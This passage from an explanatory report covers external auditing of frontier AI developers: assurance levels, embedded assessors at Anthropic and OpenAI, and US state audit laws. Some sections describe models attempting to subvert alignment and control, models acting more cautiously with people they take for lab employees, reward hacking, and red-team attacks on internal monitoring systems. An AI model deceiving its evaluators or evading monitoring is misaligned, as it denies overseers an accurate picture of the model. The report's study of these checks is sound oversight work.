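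METR's joint assessment has since gone beyond AAL-1 in some respects by covering whole companies, but it still relied partly on what the companies reported about themselves. Outside assessors now also work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, with access closer to an employee's. METR estimates $5 million for its joint work in 2026, or $1.25 million for each of the four companies, in line with the paper's figure for AAL-2.

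Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Both depend on tools that do not yet work at full scale, such as ways to prove how a company used its chips without revealing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system for confidential testing, but only on small models. In May 2026, the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss such tools, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

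A common set of levels would also help anyone combining several developers' risk assessments. In the earlier illustration, developer A's yearly risk was 2% and developer B's was 1%. If auditors had checked A's figure at AAL-3 and B's only at AAL-1, B's figure would deserve less trust, and an analyst could give it a wider uncertainty range.

### Checking one claim at each level

Suppose a developer says, "We log and review all internal use of our strongest model." An auditor would first have to establish what this means. The strongest model might be one still in training. "Review" could mean that a person reads every record, or that another AI system scans them and passes a few to a person. The table below applies the paper's levels to the claim.

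| Level | Evidence the auditor would want | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The logging policy, a signed statement from a manager and interviews with the staff in charge | Some teams may use tools that bypass the logs, or nobody may read the logs |
| AAL-2 | Samples of logs and reviewers' decisions, test requests that the auditor sends through several internal tools, and records of computing use to compare with the logs | A tool outside the sample may keep no logs, or the company may have hidden a stronger model |
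| AAL-3 | Live access to every log and internal tool, and a full account of computing use, with an alert when they do not match | Somebody may have tampered with the monitoring, or insiders may have colluded with the auditors |
| AAL-4 | Logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, hardware checks, unannounced visits and results from several audit teams | Somebody may have found an entirely new way to evade the checks, or an unknown flaw in the cryptography |

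The hardest claim to verify is that staff reviewed all activity. The auditor can use the logs to check whether staff reviewed the recorded activity, but needs a second source, such as records of computing use, to find activity that nobody recorded.

Sampling can also easily miss a problem. If the company has 40 internal tools that use the model and one keeps no logs, an auditor who checks ten tools at random has a 25% chance of finding that one. If two tools keep no logs, the chance of finding at least one is 44%. The auditor could check all 40 at greater expense, but would still miss any tool that the company had not disclosed.

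Even if the claim is true, the reviewers may not recognise dangerous behaviour when they see it. An auditor could test this by planting suspicious activity in the logs and seeing whether anybody notices.

### Independence, competence and confidentiality

Under the proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in a company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they own. Staff would have to wait for a set period before moving between a developer and an auditor. Audit firms would keep audits separate from consulting, and their fees could not depend on an audit's result.

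Audit firms should also avoid relying heavily on one client. Other industries often cap each client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, a cap that would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. A firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and would need at least seven to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that firms could take on other work.

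Under the proposal, developers would ideally not pay their auditors directly. Insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. The proposal doesn't recommend one of these models, because there is little evidence about which works best, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

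Few organisations have all the necessary skills. A lead auditor would therefore bring in specialists, for instance in biological weapons or computer security, and take responsibility for the whole audit.

Giving outsiders access creates a security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. To reduce the risk, developers could have auditors work on site or on monitored computers, and show the most sensitive documents to only a few of them. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass them.

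The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full audit report. The public would get a summary and a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. As with METR's joint assessment, readers would have to trust the auditor about whatever the summary left out.

### An auditor of auditors

After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can penalise them.

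Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a nonprofit, so it could pay higher salaries than a government agency, but the government would have final approval of its standards. It would accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from those who did poor work. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results. To make it harder for one government or industry to control the body, several governments could appoint members of its board, and many members would come from outside AI and auditing.

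A body like this would probably need new laws. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for regular public reports on how many audits take place and how good they are.

The paper's other proposals are meant to increase the supply of auditors and the demand for audits. An accreditation programme would certify basic skills and specialities such as biosecurity, and could train academics to help with audits. AAL-2 audits are supposed to come from accredited organisations, so the paper's near-term goal depends partly on a programme that did not exist when the paper came out. Legal protection would let auditors work in good faith without fear that a developer would sue them over an unfavourable result or block their accounts.

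Governments could create demand for audits by requiring them before buying AI for uses such as health care and defence. They could also settle which AI risks ordinary insurance covers, giving insurers more reason to ask for audits. Brundage told Kahn that business customers and investors might demand them as well. If a listed developer skipped audits and an accident then lowered its share price, its shareholders might sue.

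These pressures would not affect every developer. Some sell little to businesses, and Safe Superintelligence, for example, has not made selling AI a priority. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect that governments may have to require audits.

### Compliance reviews

A narrower check, which Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, covers only whether a company follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risks.

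A company can follow its own safety framework and still fall short of recommended risk-management practice. The median framework in SaferAI's study scored 18%, and a company that followed such a framework perfectly would pass a compliance review. A safer company could fail because it had promised more than it delivered. The yearly review that Anthropic plans is a compliance review. Illinois will require yearly audits from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Another law firm, Akerman, says these audits are meant to check whether developers follow their own stated protocols.

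Reviewers can test a broad promise by turning it into specific controls. For example, a company might promise to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues give five example controls for this promise, including appointing two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer records whether each control is in place, but a company could have all five and still have an incorrect safety case.

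Some promises are too vague to test like this. Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about a model's abilities and safeguards. No reviewer could find Anthropic in breach of that. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such wording with conditions that trigger a specific action. However, like California's fines, regular reviews could encourage companies to make their promises vaguer.

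Large accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and handling confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Organisations such as METR understand the technology but had never carried out a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper. A company that wanted both types of expertise could hire an accounting firm and have it bring in AI specialists.

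Reviews can also vary enormously in depth:

| | Most basic version | Most thorough version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and public statements | Also internal reports and messages, staff interviews, system logs and tests of models |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| If the company is not complying | It delays nothing | It delays certain work until it complies in key areas |
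| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

Outsiders would learn very little from the most basic version of the audit, because organisation charts and minutes mostly describe how a company intends to work. Yet the company could advertise a basic audit in the same words as a thorough one. Stating an assurance level would help readers tell them apart.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies keep more of their promises. They cite research from other settings, where employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not mentioned to senior managers. But some may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or would gain financially from a model's release.

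### Too few auditors, and clients who pay them

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Many could earn more at the companies they would audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

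Kahn reports that Brundage proposes addressing the shortage by building "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. Brundage and his co-authors also note that demand for product safety tests created a large industry of testing laboratories, although this took decades. The shortage is a strong reason not to require AAL-3 audits of every developer now, but a weaker objection to AAL-1 and AAL-2, because Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably draw on existing talent to cover most developers at those levels.

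Independence may be harder to secure. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The firm was therefore checking work it had helped to design, and it risked losing both fees if it upset Enron. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act reduced some of these conflicts, but auditors still depended on the companies that hired them, and PCAOB inspectors repeatedly found careless or box-ticking work.

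Although this record is a good reason to change who pays auditors, it does little to justify letting companies check themselves. Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts for its 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management. An auditor who depends on a client has a conflict of interest, but usually a smaller one than a company judging its own product.

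### Audits that go out of date or reward paperwork

A developer can change a filter or release a new model days after an audit ends. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit conclusion should list the conditions it depends on and stop being valid when they change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically. Auditors would still need to agree on how large a change should trigger a new review.

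GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment by outsiders with employee-like access, who would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. This would keep the results current but could make the assessors less independent. Chiodo warned that people who share an office and a social life with a company's staff find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called such arrangements "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A company could rotate its assessors, but it would then keep losing the people who understood its systems best.

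Another objection is that companies will learn to produce the documents auditors want without becoming safer. More access doesn't necessarily solve this. Chiodo said that giving an auditor a million documents is the same as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests, interview staff and attack safeguards as a real intruder would. This would make audits harder to game, but it would also make different auditors' results less comparable.

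Financial audits also have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, though much of the public believes they guarantee its absence. A published assurance level could reduce this misunderstanding if people read it. Auditors would have to make clear in an AAL-1 or AAL-2 report that they had not ruled out deception.

Unlike financial auditors, AI auditors have to test models that may behave differently if they recognise who is testing them. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that frontier models' behaviour varied with who they thought was using them. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI labs. Some older models revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, while newer ones did not. The problem most affects audits that rely mainly on testing models.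 Records of computing use and interviews with staff don't depend on how a model behaves during a test.

### Auditing without agreed standards

Financial auditors check accounts against detailed accounting rules, whereas AI auditors have to work from companies' own policies, a few laws and a loose collection of good practices. Most of these laws require a developer to have a safety framework but don't set a standard for its quality.

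*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that no fixed set of standards could keep up with the technology, and calls for a permanent body to revise the standards continually. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, urges other states to go further than Illinois and define what counts as an adequate safety framework.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, calls for binding federal standards, which government examiners would then enforce. These examiners would not depend on the company for their fees. Brundage and colleagues reply that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that using private auditors avoids concentrating too much power in one institution. The two plans could be combined, with private auditors checking companies against government standards.

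The lack of standards is a more serious problem for evaluating a company's practices than for verifying its claims. An auditor can check whether a developer logs all internal use of its strongest model even if no one has agreed how much logging is enough. But without that agreement, a government or the public cannot tell from an audit that finds no problems whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

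## External assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge. By mid-November both companies had announced arrangements with very different terms.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving this access. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable without publishing information that could help malicious actors or competitors. METR can see this information and publish its conclusions, with as much evidence as the terms allow.

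The six members of the METR team use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

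Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

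### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each agreement has its own subject, and the first assessments cover models in training and internal use.

Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that developers use to align or control it or its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

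- Training did not give models a reason to attempt subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

Apollo needs to check all four because a model could behave well in tests and differently at work.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can question saved versions of the model and read records from training and monitoring. It chooses its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

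Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly. The pilot will run for six weeks from early December, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing, and Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep the two separate.

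### How the terms compare

The table uses Transluce's and Apollo's terms for OpenAI because they are the most detailed. METR's and Goodfire's may differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and staff, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, records and documents; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | The questions agreed with each assessor |
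| Payment | None for METR's assessment of AI research, but free use of models | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Blocking or delaying publication | No veto | No results from Transluce on internal-only models; a disclosure period before publication |
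| Disagreements | METR can publicly criticise a redaction | Transluce can appeal to executives, then to a board committee |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, although it may have met a weaker commitment that companies made to the White House. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers also thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

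The most serious restriction is that Transluce can publish results only on released models, although it will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds that the internal model deceives its users, the public will not learn this from Transluce's report. The full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see them.

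Apollo is similarly restricted in publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from system records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

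OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because publishing that does not help attackers.

OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In return, Transluce can publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then tell whether Transluce chose not to investigate a question or OpenAI denied it the access it needed.

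### How much Anthropic removed

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is an early indication of what such access can produce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff on site between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

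METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also centers on a doubling of progress, caused largely by automation. The threshold uses a different baseline, so METR's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it, but the estimate is close enough to the threshold that the details matter.

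Readers can't check most of those details because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it announced in October. The difference may be because the work began two months before that announcement. According to METR, even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

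Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). It broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but repeated that the redacted information could help competitors, while accepting that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

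Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The reasons for keeping information from competitors do not explain why a committee could not see it in confidence, though a leak would harm Anthropic. The exchange also shows how little a legislature gains from a voluntary arrangement between a company and its assessor, since METR has seen the evidence but the committee has to ask the company for it.

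### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks, and the working arrangements are similar. Someone who works inside a company for months can follow up on strange answers, learn which records exist and notice when practice differs from policy.

METR lacks the legal powers of federal bank examiners in the United States, who have a right to inspect a bank's records and whose agencies can order the bank to stop unsafe practices and can fine it. Anthropic invited METR, which can't compel the company to hand over a document, fix a safeguard or delay a model. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could protest publicly but couldn't insist on staying.

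Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR therefore can't be a meaningful check, and that it also has too few staff and too little independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be.

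For a full external review of a Risk Report, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) rules out financial interests, as well as family relationships, romantic relationships and shared homes with anyone who works there. Applying the same rule to on-site assessors would answer part of Gyges' objection, but it would not give METR any legal power.

In May, METR nevertheless criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. This is some evidence of METR's independence, although criticising a survey is a much easier test than demanding that Anthropic stop using a profitable model.

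Unlike bank examiners, whose findings are usually confidential, METR can publish its conclusions, which is better for the public. But METR depends on Anthropic or public pressure for any action on those conclusions, whereas a bank examiner's agency can act on the examiner's findings itself, even when they are confidential.

### Anthropic's procedural compliance review

The yearly third-party review that Anthropic plans is a much narrower outside check, limited to the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy doesn't list which commitments count as "main", but it contains several that a reviewer could check from records:

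| What the reviewer could confirm | What would remain open |
|---|---|
| Anthropic published a Risk Report every three to six months | Whether the reports judged the risks correctly |
| It disclosed every redaction in the public version | Whether the missing text would change a reader's conclusion |
| At least 200 employees received the full report | Whether those who disagreed felt able to object |
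| The board received quarterly updates on reported breaches of the policy | Whether employees had reported the worst breaches |

The failure of Anthropic's biology filters for outside contractors shows the difference between reviewing procedures and testing safeguards. The policy requires Anthropic to keep its safeguards as it described them or report noteworthy deviations, so a procedural reviewer could check whether Anthropic disclosed the failure once it knew. But Anthropic didn't know for months, and a procedural review might not have found the fault either, because finding it required testing the filters.

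METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports judge the company's evidence and reasoning, so they do not fulfil this commitment. METR lists no procedural compliance review among its publications, and it is unclear whether another organisation has completed one. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result. Version 3 took effect in February 2026, so a review of its first full year will not be possible until early 2027.

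### Do companies act on outside findings?

An assessor with excellent access can still achieve little if the company ignores its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies had responded. Stephen Casper and his three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

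The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The researchers narrowed these to 211 that were unfavourable, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

The researchers counted a company's action as a response only if it was a specific mitigation proportionate to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the action publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

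The study is much stronger evidence that outsiders can't tell what companies do with findings than that companies ignored 86% of them. A company might have fixed a problem quietly, announced a new filter without crediting the people who showed that it was needed, or already known about the problem.

The researchers also found little evidence that governments had responded. Policymakers appeared to have taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

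The study covers reports published before assessors began work under the new arrangements. Assessors on site could ask the people responsible whether they had fixed a problem, and test the fix. However, the terms that Transluce published do not require OpenAI to respond to Transluce's findings. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance. In a simple version, a company could publish what it changed in response to each serious finding, or why it changed nothing, and let the assessor comment.

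### One assessor in several companies

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This could make its findings easier to compare, since the same people could apply the same definitions at both companies. METR's joint assessment of four companies had this advantage, but METR chose not to compare the companies.

So far METR is studying different subjects at the two companies. At Anthropic it has measured how much AI accelerates research, while at OpenAI it will study misbehaviour during one training run. Readers therefore could not use the results to rank the companies, even if METR published every detail.

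METR's tests of monitoring systems come closer to allowing a comparison. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system and had also found several. Counting vulnerabilities would still not show which system was better, because two people may find more than one person can, and the March test covered only part of Anthropic's system.

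For a fair comparison, METR would need similar access at both companies, the same amount of time and the same definition of a successful attack. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

Suppose METR hid the same 50 attacks in each company's internal activity, and one company's monitoring system caught 45 while the other's caught 35. If the scores were confidential, METR could tell each company its own score but would need permission to share the other's. Publishing both would be more useful, because a government could see which company's monitoring needed more improvement.

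Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, METR could probably publish a score unless the score revealed something in a protected category. Under terms like Transluce's, OpenAI could ask METR to remove a score that was not public, and METR could publish nothing about a system's performance on an internal-only model. METR might then be able to say only that both systems missed some attacks. The companies could avoid this by agreeing before the test, when neither knew which would do better, to publish the same few results.

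Using the same assessor at every company also risks repeating its mistakes at each one. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers had run 68% of the evaluations themselves. The few outside evaluators tended to work for several developers, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. If one of these evaluators used a test that missed a certain kind of deception, several companies could be falsely reassured. A second assessor could repeat part of the work at each company, but it would need the same access as the first.

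## Laws and pledges that require an outside auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let outside assessors in and largely set the terms themselves. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have yearly outside audits. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor by the end of 2026. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would introduce independent verification.

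The effect of an audit requirement depends heavily on whether the auditor checks the company against its own policy or against a standard someone else wrote.

### The Illinois audit requirement

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It is the first to require audits, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as otherwise very similar.

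The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. California uses the same thresholds.

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must cover the company's cybersecurity, its internal governance, and how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Companies must also publish a report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model.

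The law's duties to disclose information to the state and protect whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework and annual audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. If the first audit covers a full year under these rules, the auditor can't finish it before January 2029.

The auditor must be an independent third party and must check the company's compliance. The law firm Akerman interprets this as checking whether the company follows its own stated protocols. An auditor who also checked compliance with the Act itself could fault a company for leaving out cybersecurity, which is one of the subjects the Act requires a framework to cover, but this wouldn't establish whether the company's cybersecurity was good.

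Even a narrow compliance audit could be complicated, because companies often change their frameworks. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in the first seven months of 2026. An auditor reviewing a year like that would have to work out which promises applied on which dates, and whether the company had dropped a promise shortly before it would have broken it.

According to the Transparency Coalition, the Act also regulates who can access the audit results, how long the company keeps them and what it publishes. Publication matters to anyone comparing developers, because a confidential audit would help only the company and the state.

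Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a much smaller share. The EU can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

The fines also look small next to the price of an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit, the second of their four assurance levels, costs $1 million or more. A company that skipped its first audit and paid the maximum fine for one violation might save money. It would have less reason to skip another, because the maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, and customers or investors might punish it more than the state could. Still, the penalties alone give a company little reason to pay for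 a thorough audit when a cheaper one would satisfy the law.

The law could have effects well beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together have created a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country. A company will probably write one safety framework for all three states. An auditor in Illinois would then check the same promises that California requires the company to keep, and California's Attorney General could follow up on any breach the audit made public.

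### Audit duties that California and New York dropped

Legislators in the other two states had considered requiring audits earlier. California's SB 1047 would have required a yearly third-party audit from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California passed SB 53 a year later. An earlier version of that law would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

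New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also originally included a yearly audit requirement, but legislators removed it before passing the bill in June 2025.

Both states were left mainly with a duty to disclose. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a broader shift from relying on developers' own documents to having them independently verified. One state is weak evidence of a shift, although California and Virginia have taken up the related question of who should be allowed to do the verifying.

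### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

In October 2026 the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, credited California, Illinois and Virginia with laying the groundwork for audits. Their measures deal with "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would check whether developers follow safety rules. The coalition isn't neutral, since its staff commented on the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones.

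| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Asks the state's Government Operations Agency to bring together working groups, which will develop standards and procedures for these organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of these organisations and recommend a law |

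None of the three requires a frontier developer to have an audit, but they could affect the Illinois audits, because auditors may work in several states and the largest developers are mostly based in California. If AB 1405 covers safety assessments of frontier models, an organisation such as METR might have to register before working inside a Californian company.

A register makes it easier to find auditors and to exclude bad ones, but being listed is little evidence of competence unless auditors must pass a test to join. A demanding test could leave too few auditors, because only a few hundred people do this kind of work full-time. Virginia's legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027, so a licensing system could exist before the first Illinois audits begin, but it would be largely untested.

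The states also lack a detailed standard for auditors to apply. According to the Transparency Coalition, legislators are starting from the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023 and is now updating. The framework is voluntary and describes how an organisation should think about its risks. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so an auditor could not use it alone to decide whether a frontier developer's safeguards were adequate.

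### Independent verification and the federal draft

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act uses independent verification. Under this approach, a public authority generally licenses private organisations as verifiers. A developer goes to a verifier, which examines the developer or its models against a set of standards and certifies those that pass. In return, the developer gets some advantage, usually legal protection.

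Under the first version of California's SB 813, from 2025, for example, the state's Attorney General would have licensed the verifiers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The later version focuses on developing standards and procedures.

Such an advantage gives companies a reason to seek scrutiny even if no law requires it. Verifiers could also revise their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law, and pay specialists more than governments usually do.

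But the reward can do harm if the verification is poor. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, they will prefer lenient ones, and stricter ones will lose business. People injured by a certified but poorly checked model would then find it harder to sue than if its developer had skipped verification and remained fully liable. The licensing authority would need to inspect verifiers' work and withdraw licences, much as the PCAOB inspects financial auditors in the United States.

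The value of any federal scheme depends on who licenses the verifiers, what they certify and how much protection a developer receives. A developer should receive much less protection for a certificate that it follows its own policy than for one showing that its safeguards meet a demanding outside standard.

Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had overtaken the principles in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus was "elusive".

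### Could federal law displace the state audits?

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal AI law could set a minimum and let states require more, in which case Illinois could keep its audits. It could instead forbid states to regulate frontier developers, which might end the Illinois requirement before the first audit.

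President Trump has pushed for the second kind of result. In December 2025 he signed an executive order to protect companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by varying state laws. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge a state law in court, for example, but it can't repeal the law.

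Preempting state AI laws would take an act of Congress, and attempts so far have failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House has since proposed a legislative framework that would preempt state AI laws and avoid creating new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted it when AGORA collected the text in July.

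Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that if all fifty states required different audits, the audits would take up much of the time of the very few people qualified to do them, and might not make anyone safer. This argument is weaker against today's laws, because California, New York and Illinois have similar rules and only Illinois requires an audit.

Much would also depend on what replaced the state rules. If Congress replaced the Illinois requirement with optional verification, the developers with the weakest safeguards, for whom an audit would be most useful, could decline it.

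### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

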